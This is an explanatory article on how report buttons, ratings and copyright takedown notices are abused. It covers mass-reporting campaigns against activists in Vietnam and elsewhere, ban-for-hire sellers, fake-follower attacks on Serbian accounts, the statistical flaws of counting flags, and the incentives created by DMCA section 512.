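# Weaponised flagging and the abuse of correction channels

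## What correction channels are and why they attract abuse

A correction channel is any mechanism that lets people outside a system report that something is wrong and change what the system does. Examples include the report button under a social media post, star ratings, edits to an encyclopedia, copyright takedown notices, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a chatbot's answer. Operators of large systems depend on them because no staff can check everything that users post or that a model writes. That dependence also makes the channels worth abusing. Someone who cannot delete a critic's account may still get the platform to delete it by complaining.

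The most familiar channel is the flag, a user's report that an item or account breaks a rule or is false. *What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) opens with a case from Facebook. A user posted a still of two men kissing from the British soap opera EastEnders. Several others flagged it as graphic sexual content, and Facebook took it down, then restored it and apologised after a public row. The flaggers didn't need to hack anything, because the reporting tool Facebook had given them worked as designed.

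Blocking or muting an account changes only what one person sees, whereas users flag a post to request action across the whole site. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023), an interview study of 25 people who flag, draws this distinction and reports that interviewees tended to block to protect themselves and flag to protect others. Flagging's site-wide reach also makes it useful to anyone who wants a post removed for everybody.

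### The parts of a channel

Every correction channel has a rule about who may use it. On Yahoo Answers, a now-closed question-and-answer site, new users could post only five questions and 20 answers a day, but anyone could file unlimited abuse reports, with no penalty for false ones. Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015) studied 10 million of those reports in *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*. By contrast, in 2014 YouTube gave selected people and organisations, its "super flaggers", the power to flag up to 20 videos at a time. One was a counter-terrorism unit of London's Metropolitan Police.

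The operator then has to turn many signals into one decision, and the simplest method is to count them. Once the number of flags or ratings passes a set level, a threshold rule automatically removes the item, holds it temporarily or just places it in a reviewer's queue. A milder option is downweighting, or lowering a source's influence on what a system shows or says without removing it. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) describes a Facebook plan in which flags would help pick out suspect stories and outside fact-checkers would judge them. A story judged false would either disappear or carry a "disputed" mark and sink in the news feed. Downweighting does less damage than removal when the complaint is false, but its target is also less likely to notice.

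On most sites, an employee or contractor then reviews the flagged item and passes doubtful cases to a policy team, which can overrule the users who flagged it. YouTube's team kept the footage of Neda, an Iranian woman shot during the 2009 street protests, because it judged the footage newsworthy, even though many users had flagged it and it broke the site's rules on violence.

Finally, appeals vary widely in quality. They matter most to the victims of false flags, but operators usually build them last. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's automated moderation deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the European Commission also criticised Meta's appeals because users could not explain themselves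 or attach evidence.

### The two errors

A channel fails when its operator acts on a false complaint or ignores a true one. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a similar choice between enforcing too narrowly, which misses violations, and enforcing too broadly, which punishes people who did nothing wrong.

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. By mid-2026 its precision, a measure of how often enforcement is correct, averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures cover all enforcement, whatever prompted it, so they do not show how many of the errors began with a malicious flag.

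Ignored complaints are harder to count because they leave no decision to correct later. The evidence is mostly testimony. Zhang and colleagues interviewed one person who had waited about a week for Twitter to remove a post after the company told him it would. Others had stopped expecting an answer, and several said that being ignored made them less likely to flag again. This error reinforces itself, because a channel that ignores honest users gradually loses them, and the people still using it may be the ones running campaigns.

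Reducing wrongful removals tends to leave more harmful content up, and vice versa. In early 2025 Meta began requiring more confidence before removing content, sometimes with several layers of review, and halved its mistakes in the United States within about a quarter. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, as measured by Meta, rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to more people sharing such content and partly to the effort to make fewer mistakes. The increase is small and may well have been worth accepting in exchange for fewer wrongful removals. For less severe violations, Meta also began to rely more on user reports before acting, which gives flags more weight.

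### Why closing the channel does not help

Removing the report button would stop false flags, but the operator would lose its fastest way to find bad posts. On Yahoo Answers, users reported half of the bad posts within ten minutes. Inspectors checked the reports, and about 97% of the questions and answers marked as abusive were gone the same day they appeared.

Internal testing is a poor substitute for reports from users. In March and April 2026, the AI company Anthropic made three changes that worsened its programming tool, Claude Code, for some users. One change contained a bug. Software that should have cleared the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, kept clearing it on every later turn, which made the tool forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code review, several kinds of test, and the staff's own use of the product all failed to catch the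 bug. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic wrote that users' complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that neither internal use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the faults. It credited the people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the repairs possible. Useful reports arrived mixed with useless ones, so if the company had shut out user reports to avoid the noise, it would also have lost the information it needed to fix the faults.

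The Digital Services Act requires large platforms in the European Union to offer simple ways to report illegal content and effective ways to challenge moderation decisions, so they cannot close these channels. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram offered neither (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta has since accepted binding commitments and has four months to carry them out. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users will reach the reporting tools in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and people who appeal will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three supporting files. These changes help honest users, but the shorter reporting process also makes it easier for hostile groups to file false reports.

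### Why a count of flags can mislead

In this invented example, a post reaches 1,000 viewers. If the post is harmful, 2% of viewers flag it, producing about 20 flags. If it is harmless, 0.1% still flag it out of dislike or by accident, producing about 1 flag. The operator sets a threshold rule that hides any post with ten flags.

As long as each viewer decides alone, this works very well. A harmful post falls short of ten flags roughly once in 200 cases, and a harmless post reaches ten about once in ten million. Each flag is 20 times as likely to come from a viewer of a harmful post as from a viewer of a harmless one (0.02 divided by 0.001), while each viewer who stays silent shifts the odds slightly the other way (0.98 divided by 0.999). For ten flags and 990 silent viewers the combined ratio is

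20¹⁰ × (0.98/0.999)⁹⁹⁰ ≈ 57,000

so the evidence favours "harmful" by about 57,000 to one.

Now one person with ten accounts flags a harmless post. The count is again ten, and the post disappears. But the ten accounts reflect one person's decision, so the calculation should include one flag instead of ten. The ratio becomes 20 × (0.98/0.999)⁹⁹⁰, which is about one in nine million. The display shows "10 flags" in both cases, but the correct reading changes from near-certainty that the post is harmful to near-certainty that it is not, because the flags are no longer independent of one another.

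Raising the threshold does not fix the rule. At 30 flags, the attacker needs 30 accounts, and the truly harmful post, with its 20 honest flags, now stays up. A fixed threshold also cannot suit audiences of every size. A harmful post with 200 viewers gets about four flags and never reaches ten, while a harmless post with 10,000 viewers gets about ten without an attack.

A similar audience effect appeared on Yahoo Answers, where people who posted more also received more valid flags. The site had suspended only about half of the 1% of users with the most flags. When Kayes and colleagues adjusted flag counts for how much each person posted, the suspended share of the top 1% rose to about 64%. Around 40% of all suspended users had never received a flag, so having no flags is also weak evidence that a user follows the rules. Adjusting for activity makes the count fairer, but it doesn't correct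 for one person flagging from ten accounts.

Computer scientists use the term Sybil accounts for multiple accounts that one person or group controls but that are counted as separate people. The name comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which studied networks of computers that protect themselves by giving the same task to several supposedly separate machines. This protection fails if one machine can pose as many. Douceur proved that such forgery is always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. One of his results closely fits account registration. If a system requires each newcomer to perform a task that takes substantial resources, but checks newcomers one after another, a single attacker can do the task, free up those resources and return under a new name as often as he likes.

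More sophisticated methods also assume that users judge stories independently. Tschiatschek and colleagues estimate the chance that a story is false by multiplying together each user's probability of flagging or not flagging it, which is valid only under that assumption. They tested the approach in a simulation on a network of 4,039 Facebook users, some of whom labelled stories correctly 90% of the time and some only 10%. An algorithm that treated everyone as equally reliable did worse as the share of hostile users grew, while one that learned each user's accuracy from experts' verdicts stayed effective even with a hostile majority. This result supports using reputation weights, which make a person's flags count for more or less according to their record. However, the simulated spammers were easy to identify because they were consistently wrong, whereas a real attacker can build a good record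 by flagging accurately before starting to abuse it.

Flags can also lack independence when no fake accounts are involved. Several interviewees in *Cleaning Up the Streets* flagged posts because friends asked them to, in group chats or private messages. Most said they looked at the post first and decided for themselves, but one said, "I might flag the post without even checking it." A flag like that is sincere, in that he trusts the friend, but it gives the platform almost no information beyond the friend's own flag.

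### Who abuses the channels

Flagging appeals to states and their supporters because it can remove critics without a court order and makes the platform, not the government, look like the censor. In Vietnam, for example, a network falsely reported the government's critics. Coordinated false flagging meant to get an account or item wrongly removed is usually called mass reporting.

Paid services sell the same thing to anyone who wants it. They may have no interest in the target, and because they have no followers to call on, they have a strong incentive to use automation and Sybil accounts.

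Rivals have a private stake in abusing these channels. Crawford and Gillespie mention flags as weapons between professional competitors, and research on online games has found players reporting teammates they blamed for losing. On rating sites, a shop may attack a competitor's score or inflate its own. The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on platform safety, observes that campaigns to lower a score tend to come from informal groups with an ideological motive, while campaigns to raise one tend to be financially motivated and run by whoever benefits. It gives no figures for this.

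Flagging is hard to classify as abuse when sincere people coordinate it openly. From 2007 until at least 2011, a group of bloggers ran "Operation Smackdown", which directed supporters to flag pro-Muslim videos on YouTube as promoting terrorism. They published lists of targets and celebrated each removal. The participants were real people with real accounts who, as far as anyone can tell, believed what they were reporting. Fans of Chinese celebrities have organised just as publicly to get posts critical of their idols removed. Taylor Swift's fans also organised, on X, to report fake pornographic images of her, and few people would call that abuse. Coordination alone therefore cannot be the test. The Swift campaign differs from the others in whether the complaints were true, which someone has to check by looking at the content.

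Flag data give platforms little evidence of a flagger's intent. The platform receives a flag, a time and a category from a menu. A prank, a grudge, a bullying campaign and an honest objection all produce the same kind of record, and Crawford and Gillespie conclude that "it is often impossible to tell the difference." A burst of flags within an hour may mean that a hired service has started work, or that something vile has just spread widely. Asking the people involved does not settle the question either. In 2012 critics accused a conservative group, Truth4Time, of organising its members to flag pro-gay groups on Facebook. One of its administrators replied that it had formed because pro-gay activists were flagging its members' posts, and both accounts could be true.

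Figures on abuse include only the abuse that somebody detected. Kayes and colleagues concluded that users of Yahoo Answers generally did not misuse the report button, since people who filed more reports also had more of them upheld (the correlation was 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers). The correlation does not establish this, because it would be 1.0 even if every user filed one false report for each true one. A false flag that fooled the inspector would also have been counted as valid. Interviews have a similar gap. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study knew of trolls and hateful groups who had got people suspended with fake reports, but none of the 25 admitted to misusing a flag.

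## Mass reporting of social media accounts

Vietnamese activists lost their Facebook accounts to false complaints years before the company acted against mass reporting. In mid-2014 Facebook suspended the pages of several well-known campaigners for "abuse", and they could no longer log in. One of them, Angelina Trang Huynh, blamed the "opinion shapers", commentators whom the ruling Communist Party recruits to defend it online, according to Global Voices' *Vietnamese government opinion shapers target activist Facebook pages* (2014).

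### Vietnam

In 2016 the Vietnamese army set up Force 47, whose soldiers run pro-government pages and argue against "wrong views" alongside their normal duties. The general in charge put its strength at 10,000 in 2017, according to Reuters' *Influencer army wages information warfare on Facebook* (2021). A private Facebook group, E47, brought together soldiers, police officers and civilians who tried to get posts they disliked removed by reporting them to Facebook.

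The Intercept's *Facebook Lets Vietnam's Cyberarmy Target Dissidents, Rejecting a Celebrity's Plea* (2020) gives an inside account of E47, a group with over 3,400 members. Many used their own names and photographs, and the administrators included two newspaper editors. One member would propose a target, such as a blogger or a rights organisation, and others would falsely report the target for posting threats, suicide content or pornography. Members also passed critics' details to the police. The Intercept could not establish whether the state ran E47 or merely benefited from it.

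Facebook locked the page of the Association of Brave Writers, a dissident group, soon after E47 had reported it. The page came back months later, but in June 2018 the association told followers it was moving to another website because Facebook had penalised it so often. Luat Khoa, an independent news outlet that the government blocks inside Vietnam, lost access to Facebook's fast-loading article format after an E47 campaign, and its editors say their traffic fell by more than half. In both cases, the evidence that the complaints caused the penalties is their timing. Facebook has not confirmed the connection.

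In October 2018, the singer and democracy activist Do Nguyen Mai Khoi showed Facebook what E47 was doing. The following June the company replied that it had reviewed earlier accounts on E47's target list and that they "were correctly actioned". In a call that December, a policy manager told her that Facebook acted against a coordinated network only if it also relied on fake identities. He said of complaints in general, "We don't care if it's a government reporting it." The remark is sensible in that a post either breaks a rule or doesn't, whoever complains, but a platform that never looks at who is complaining loses its best evidence that a thousand complaints result from a single decision.

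Facebook changed course in July 2021, when it removed E47 for "coordinating attempts to mass report content". A company source told Reuters that the removal was one of the largest under the mass-reporting policy. Many Force 47 groups stayed up because their members used their real names and so broke no rules.

A second removal followed on 1 December 2021. Gleicher, head of security policy at Facebook's parent company Meta, announced it in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*. The removed network had tried to get activists and other public critics of the government thrown off Facebook. It relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, and it filed hundreds, in some cases thousands, of complaints against its targets. Duplicate accounts inflate the apparent number of complainants, as Sybil accounts do, and mixing in authentic accounts makes the group look genuine.

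Many of the operators also kept fake accounts that posed as the target, then reported the target's real account as the impostor. Pearson (2021), in *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*, cites David Agranovich, who led the company's work against such networks, as the source for this. Impersonation complaints are harder to check than most. A reviewer can tell whether a post contains pornography by looking at it, but an impersonation claim requires the reviewer to work out which of two accounts belongs to the person in the photographs.

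It is less clear who was behind the network. Agranovich said it was separate from E47, but activists quoted by Keeton-Olsen (2023) in *The Vietnamese military has a troll army and Facebook is its weapon* said they were the same. Several activists had infiltrated E47 and watched its members plan attacks, but only Meta could see which accounts had filed the complaints, so Agranovich's version is probably more accurate. Gleicher did not attribute the network to the government in the announcement. Some of the network's accounts openly advertised takedowns as a commercial service, so at least part of the work may have been for money.

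Nguyen Van Dai, founder of the Brotherhood for Democracy and one of the targets, told Radio Free Asia (*Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*) that abusers had got his account suspended five times since January 2021, for about a month each time. He welcomed Meta's removal of those abusers' accounts. The Vietnamese army's newspaper said Meta had removed accounts hostile to the government, nearly the opposite of what Agranovich had said.

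In February 2023 Facebook imposed a three-day lockout on Van Hai Nguyen, a Vietnamese blogger living in Los Angeles, after he posted a translation of news reports about a state-owned bank. His page had already received 31 strikes in 2019 and 2020. He told Keeton-Olsen that he could not find out who had flagged him. A temporary lockout is enough for an attacker in a case like this, because the news is old by the time Nguyen gets his account back. Legal Initiatives for Vietnam (2024), a pro-democracy group, still lists false reports among the activities of the government's online forces.

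False reports can also help a government suppress posts more widely and less visibly than legal requests do. Facebook usually hides a post that breaks Vietnamese law only inside Vietnam, and counts the restriction in a public report. If a reviewer decides that the post breaks Facebook's own rules, Facebook removes it worldwide and leaves it out of that count. Facebook reported just under 1,000 legal restrictions in Vietnam for the first half of 2022, fewer than in Thailand or Taiwan, but Vietnamese opposition groups say the campaign is much larger than this figure suggests.

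### Bolivia and Cuba

*Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Franklin and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's removal of a Bolivian network of 1,041 Facebook accounts, 450 Pages, 14 Groups and 130 Instagram accounts. Its operators used fake accounts to run Pages that posed as independent media. One Page reached two million followers, according to JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks*. The operators also used some of the same accounts to file large numbers of false reports against real news organisations and members of the opposition. Had the reports succeeded, the network would have removed competing outlets as well as critics.

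Meta found the network while investigating suspected mass reporting, and linked it to the Bolivian government and the ruling party, Movimiento al Socialismo. Some of those involved called themselves "digital warriors". Government supporters protested, and Pressenza's *Supporters of the ruling party are finding themselves deplatformed* cites a local report that all the banned accounts belonged to people on the government's side. That would be true of any pro-government network, whether its accounts were real or fake, so it does not contradict Meta's finding. Nimmo and colleagues give totals and an attribution for Bolivia but no example of a false complaint, so readers have to rely on Meta's account of the mass reporting.

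They also describe a network linked to the Cuban government that published attacks on its opponents and called on people to report them, "with no success". They do not explain why it failed. One difference is that the Bolivian operators filed the complaints themselves, while the Cubans asked an audience to do it. Meta has not published how many of the Bolivian complaints led to a removal, so they may have failed just as often.

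### Bans for hire

ProPublica investigated a seller of bans known as "OBN", who may be one person or several. OBN wrote in 2022 that he had made "about $300k just off banning and unbanning pages". His customers included jilted lovers, jealous friends and business rivals. After Meta banned an account, he often offered to restore it for up to $5,000, and the bans and reactivations could continue until the victim ran out of money or refused to pay.

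OBN looked for people who earned their living from Instagram. Kristian Murphy, a music manager with more than 300,000 followers, was earning $15,000 to $20,000 a month from his account when OBN threatened it. Meta disabled it within hours. Danii Banks, a model with close to 8 million followers, estimated her lost income at $300,000. A few thousand dollars to get an account back can look cheap to someone losing that kind of income. OBN told Tiara Johnson, a former adult performer, that somebody had paid him $3,000 to ban her. She paid him the same amount to undo the ban, but never got her account back and sued Meta.

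Meta's poor customer service kept OBN's business going. Anyone could report an account, and Meta's automated systems and human reviewers sometimes acted quickly on a false report, while the owner struggled to reach a person who could reverse the decision. OBN sold, or pretended to sell, the help that Meta was failing to provide. Kay Jenkins, a Miami estate agent and model, paid a total of more than $10,000, part of it to a supposed Meta employee who turned out to be OBN himself. She believed she was paying for access to somebody inside the company, which only makes sense if the ordinary way of getting help doesn't work.

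The $300,000 figure is a boast by OBN, who was advertising his services. Meta's spokesperson said that in most cases he had lied about being able to ban or restore accounts, but acknowledged that he had some short-term success in getting accounts removed by abusing the company's systems. Both are probably true, because a few real bans would make his empty threats believable. More than half a dozen people, with over 45 million followers between them, told ProPublica that they had lost accounts shortly after he threatened to report them. Threats made before a ban are better evidence of his involvement than suspicions formed afterwards, but they don't isolate the effect of false reports, since in some cases OBN also broke into accounts and posted offensive material himself.

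After a ProPublica reporter visited a man the investigation had connected to OBN, OBN announced that he was "done with banning" and would sell account claims and verification instead. Meta sent the man a cease-and-desist letter about two weeks after ProPublica asked the company about OBN, and also banned him from its platforms.

*The Insta-mafia*, an investigation by Kayser-Bril (2021) for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, found that a few dozen teenagers, apparently living mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, used automated reports to get Instagram accounts suspended. They then used Facebook's recovery process, which is meant to help people who have lost their accounts, to claim the accounts as their own, and resold them for $20 to $50 each. The theft depended on weaknesses in both the reporting and recovery channels.

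A group in Pakistan had more political aims. It sold a reporting tool for $10 and distributed a list of about 400 targets in forty countries. They included members of the Ahmadi religious minority, Baloch and Pashtun separatists, atheists, feminists, journalists and advocates of gay and transgender rights. Kayser-Bril could not tell how the group chose them. One man on the list, an atheist in Belfast, said Facebook had blocked hundreds of his posts over seven years, but he didn't know whether the group had ever attacked him.

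AlgorithmWatch also surveyed 75 Facebook users in Great Britain, and 21 said that Facebook had blocked or suspended them at some point. The sample was not representative, and the answers do not show how many of the 21 had faced false reports. Every victim of these groups whom Kayser-Bril interviewed called the appeal routes illusory. Trista Hendren, a publisher of feminist books in Norway, said that official procedures had never helped her and that only personal contacts at Facebook could restore an account or post. Facebook replied that it had "invested significantly in technology" to detect coordinated or automated reporting.

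### Fake followers in Serbia

In Serbia, attackers appear to have got Instagram accounts suspended by following them from fake accounts. Students had led large protests there since November 2024, when part of the railway station in Novi Sad collapsed and killed 16 people. Instagram was the students' main way of reaching the public. In mid-November 2025, accounts run by the movement Students in Blockade suddenly gained large numbers of foreign followers that looked fake. Global Voices' *Similar type of bot attacks target Instagram profiles of Serbian student movement* reports that the students saw mass reports for inappropriate content at the same time. Instagram suspended some of the accounts and restored them the same day, after the students raised the alarm and a digital security helpline contacted Meta.

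Platforms penalise sudden growth in fake followers because people buy followers to look popular. This makes sense only if the account's owner bought them. Instagram lets strangers follow a public account without the owner's approval, so an enemy can buy fake followers for the account and have the platform's own defences penalise it, without needing to flag it. Fake accounts are also plentiful. Meta (2026) reported acting against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and estimated that fakes made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active users.

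A larger wave followed in January 2026. According to SHARE Foundation's *Instagram Sabotage* (2026), about twenty accounts went down in the middle of the month, including those of the news outlets Radar and Nova and the civil society organisation CRTA. A week later several outlets had another influx of followers, and at one point a third of the news site Nova.rs's followers were in India. On the last weekend of the month, the targets included an exiled activist, a local news portal and the leader of an opposition movement. Attacks tended to begin on Friday evenings, which is relevant to how platforms staff weekend support.

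SHARE, a Serbian digital rights organisation, thinks that surges in followers probably triggered automatic suspensions, but says nobody has conclusively documented how. Among its own cases, Radar and Nova.rs lost their accounts after a surge, but CRTA lost its account without one, and the outlet Zoomer kept its account despite one. False reports may explain some of the difference. MFRR's *Serbia* (2026), a statement by a coalition of press freedom groups, counts at least 12 attacks on media outlets and photojournalists between 8 and 30 January. It describes two photojournalists whose accounts Instagram suspended after dozens of fake profiles filed false reports against them. If an account was hit by both tactics, only Meta could say which one triggered the suspension.

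SHARE collected testimony from twenty users whose accounts Instagram had suspended. Most had received a standard notice with no specific explanation, and the automated support could not deal with their circumstances. Most eventually reached a human reviewer, who promptly restored the account. The Serbian targets fared much better than OBN's victims, but they were also much better connected, and international organisations contacted Meta on their behalf. Even a short absence did harm, as somebody set up a fake account in Radar's name while the real one was missing.

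Nobody has identified the attackers. Djordje Krivokapić, SHARE's founder, said in November that they might be the government, its private allies, foreign actors or someone else, and that an operation of this size needed money and organisation. Earlier that month, hundreds of identical automated comments had appeared on the Instagram posts of Sloboden Pechat, a newspaper in North Macedonia. Its editors believed the aim was a "shadow ban", in which a platform quietly shows an account to fewer people. To protect the profile, they made it private, so only existing followers could see its posts. Božidar Spirovski, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Global Voices on the case, pointed out that bots are a paid service with countless providers.

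### Interviews with targets and flaggers

Researchers have mostly studied mass reporting by asking its targets about their experiences. *The weaponization of platform governance* (Meisner, 2023) draws on interviews with social media creators who had been mass reported. It describes a form of harassment that is hard to escape because it uses the platform's own rules, and because a penalised account may also lose access to the platform's support. *The assemblages of flagging and de-platforming against marginalised content creators* (Are, 2023) is based on 12 interviews with creators in the United Kingdom, Ireland, Italy, Australia and the United States. They described emotional and financial harm, and Are argues that malicious flagging should itself count as online abuse. A related study, *The Emotional and Financial Impact of De-Platforming on Creators at the Margins* (Are and Briggs), surveyed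 123 people who had posted nude or sex-work content and lost access to Instagram or TikTok.

These studies give good evidence of the harm a removal does, but much weaker evidence of what caused it. Are's interviewees believed that malicious flags had brought them down, but as she acknowledges in *Flagging as a silencing tool* (2024), people who lose an account cannot be sure whether anyone reported it. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) cites an earlier survey in which Black and transgender users often lost posts that had followed the rules, which can happen through biased moderation without any campaign. Meta's automated systems have also banned people over false accusations of child sexual exploitation, as TechCrunch's *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (2026) reports, and a person banned that way could easily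 suspect an enemy of reporting them.

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 25 people who flag posts. They recruited through Twitter, Craigslist and the neighbourhood site Nextdoor, and gave priority to people from marginalised groups, who tend to see more abuse. Sixteen participants were Black and 18 lived in the United States. All had flagged at least one post in the month before their interview, which lasted between 30 and 90 minutes. A sample like this can show how people think about flags, but not how common each view is.

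Many participants believed that a post with more flags was more likely to come down. One thought that moderators might ignore a single flag but would act once others joined in. Another "liked" offensive posts, hoping they would spread, attract more flags and force the platform to review them sooner. None of them had inside knowledge, and platforms deny that it works this way. But people who believe it have a reason to recruit their friends, so the belief produces coordinated flagging whether or not it is correct.

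Four participants thought platforms should consider a person's reporting history, for example by giving lower priority to someone who had abused flags before. In a separate survey, *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), 20 respondents asked for protection against malicious flagging. They wanted platforms to verify that a human had sent each flag and that no political agenda lay behind it. Checking that the sender is human is at least a technical problem, but a flag contains no record of whether the sender had a political agenda.

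### Whether the number of reports matters

Platforms have long said that mass reporting alone does not get content removed. In 2014 Facebook told The Verge, for the article *Facebook's report abuse button has become a tool of global oppression*, that getting many people to report something would not bring it down unless it also broke a rule. Instagram tells users that the number of reports does not determine whether it removes a post. TikTok (2021) went further and said that mass reporting leads neither to automatic removal nor to "a greater likelihood of removal" by its safety team.

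Instagram's statement could be perfectly true and mass reporting could still work. Suppose that reviewers wrongly remove a harmless post 1% of the time. If 100 complaints about one post lead to 100 separate reviews, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one review goes wrong is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A platform can prevent this by merging all complaints about a post into a single review, which brings the risk back to 1%. Attackers can then report many of the account's posts instead. If the account has 500 harmless posts and each gets one review, the platform will wrongly remove about five, and the owner can lose the account after enough penalties. The platform in this example has no threshold rule, and every reviewer applies the same standard to every post.

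Reports also determine which accounts a reviewer looks at. Rules on nudity or hate speech are broad, and somebody who has posted for years has probably broken one. If a campaign reports a critic's old posts while nobody reports the government's supporters, accurate reviews will still produce one-sided enforcement. That may be part of what Facebook meant when it told Mai Khoi that it had acted correctly against E47's targets. OBN seems to have understood this, since sellers like him often chose people whose pictures came close to breaking the nudity rules.

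An admission by Twitter is the clearest evidence that the volume of reports matters. In December 2021, just after the company banned posting photographs of private people without their consent, far-right activists used the new rule to report journalists and researchers who studied extremism. Twitter said that it had received a "significant amount" of coordinated and malicious reports and that its enforcement teams had made several errors, according to The Hill's *Twitter says it mistakenly suspended accounts after 'coordinated and malicious reports'*. Engadget's *Twitter mistakenly suspended users after extremists abused its private image policy* reports that the company wrongly suspended 12 journalists and researchers. Twitter blamed its mistakes on the number of reports, but the rule's newness and vagueness probably contributed as much.

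Meta's conduct is less direct evidence for the same conclusion. Its spokesperson conceded that OBN had sometimes succeeded, and Meta still lists mass reporting among the threats its security teams work against. That listing isn't proof, because large numbers of false reports waste reviewers' time even when they all fail.

In April 2026 TikTok rejected an article about "mass-reporting services" as anecdotal, and said it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed between October and December 2025. But this figure covers removals of every kind, most of which may have had nothing to do with mass reporting. It also leaves out wrongful removals that the owner never appealed, or appealed and lost.

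No published audit or experiment appears to have measured how the number of reports affects the chance of removal. *A feast for trolls* (2021), one of the nearest studies, describes a project in which volunteers and staff reported about 1,250 toxic messages to social media platforms, which removed about 500 of them. As the number of volunteers grew from about 100 to about 1,000, monthly reports tripled, while the share of reported messages that platforms removed fell from nearly 60% to 30%. This fall does not show that repeated reports make a message less likely to be removed, because the extra volunteers were reporting more messages and the study did not compare one report on a message with fifty. The later volunteers may have been worse at recognising what breaks a rule.

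*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) used a year of data from the European Union's public database of moderation decisions to measure how long illegal content stayed online on five large platforms, which in some cases was weeks or months. The database does not allow the same kind of audit for false reports. A typical entry, TikTok's *Statement of reason details* (2026), records that TikTok removed an item for harassment "in response to a report", but not how many reports TikTok had received or who sent them.

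Outsiders can therefore document a public call to report someone, an advertisement for bans or a sudden jump in followers, as well as the suspension and restoration of the account. Only the platform can see how many complaints arrived, from how many people, and whether a person or a program made the decision. To test whether the number of reports affects that decision, outsiders would have to file false reports, which breaks the platforms' rules and could harm the account owners. A platform could test this safely with old records. It could have fresh reviewers judge a sample of reported posts without seeing the number of reports, then check whether harmless posts with many reports had been removed more often than harmless posts with one.

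## False copyright and other legal takedown notices

A copyright complaint can do more damage than many ordinary flags, because a platform that ignores it may have to pay for the infringement. A user who files an ordinary flag is asking the platform to apply its own rules. In the United States, the platform usually risks nothing by refusing, since Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects it from most lawsuits over what users post. Section 230 does not cover copyright, where a different law protects platforms on stricter terms.

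### Why platforms remove first

Congress added section 512 to US copyright law in 1998, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It shields a platform from damages for infringing material that users upload, as long as the platform removes the material "expeditiously" after receiving a proper notice. The sender must identify the work and the alleged copy, give contact details, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender swears under penalty of perjury only to having authority to act for the owner of the work, so a mistaken or dishonest claim that the post infringes is not perjury.

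Section 512 also generally protects the platform from the user whose post it removes in good faith, even if the post turns out to be lawful. The two possible errors therefore cost the platform very different amounts. Suppose that wrongly removing a post costs $5 in support time and lost goodwill, while wrongly keeping one costs $750, normally the lowest sum a US court can award per work in statutory damages. If p is the probability that a notice is valid, removal is cheaper whenever

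750p > 5(1 − p)

which is true for any p above about 0.7%. A platform that looked only at cost would remove the post even if 99 of every 100 such notices were false. Most infringements never reach a court, but even if only one ignored notice in ten did, the platform would still remove any post with more than about a 6% chance of infringing.

False notices can lead to the loss of a whole account, not just one post. To keep its protection, a platform must have a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", and platforms usually do this by counting strikes. YouTube can close a channel after three copyright strikes within 90 days, so three successful false notices in that period can remove all of a channel's videos, including those nobody complained about.

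### Answering a false notice

A user can reply with a counter-notice, which states under penalty of perjury that the platform removed the material by mistake. The platform forwards it to the complainant and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant files a lawsuit first. A video of a recent demonstration may lose much of its news value in that time. The counter-notice must also include the user's name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court, so a protester who suspects that a hostile stranger sent the notice would have to give that stranger a home address.

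Complainants rarely sue. YouTube lets uploaders dispute claims made through its automatic matching system. If an uploader persists through the whole process, the video goes back up and the claimant has to sue. In 2025, 10,698 claims reached that point and fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit. Some of the claimants who gave up may have been right but unwilling to pay a lawyer, so the figure doesn't mean that 99% of the claims were false.

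Section 512(f) is supposed to deter false notices. Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing owes damages, including legal fees, to the people harmed. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of Stephanie Lenz's toddler dancing to a Prince song, and Lenz sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that a copyright owner must consider fair use, the US exception for uses such as comment and parody, before sending a notice. But it also ruled that a sender who sincerely believes the material is infringing has not knowingly misrepresented it, even if that belief is unreasonable. Lenz and Universal settled in 2018, after 11 years. The ruling leaves careless senders fairly safe, and to win damages from a dishonest one, the victim must prove what the sender knew.

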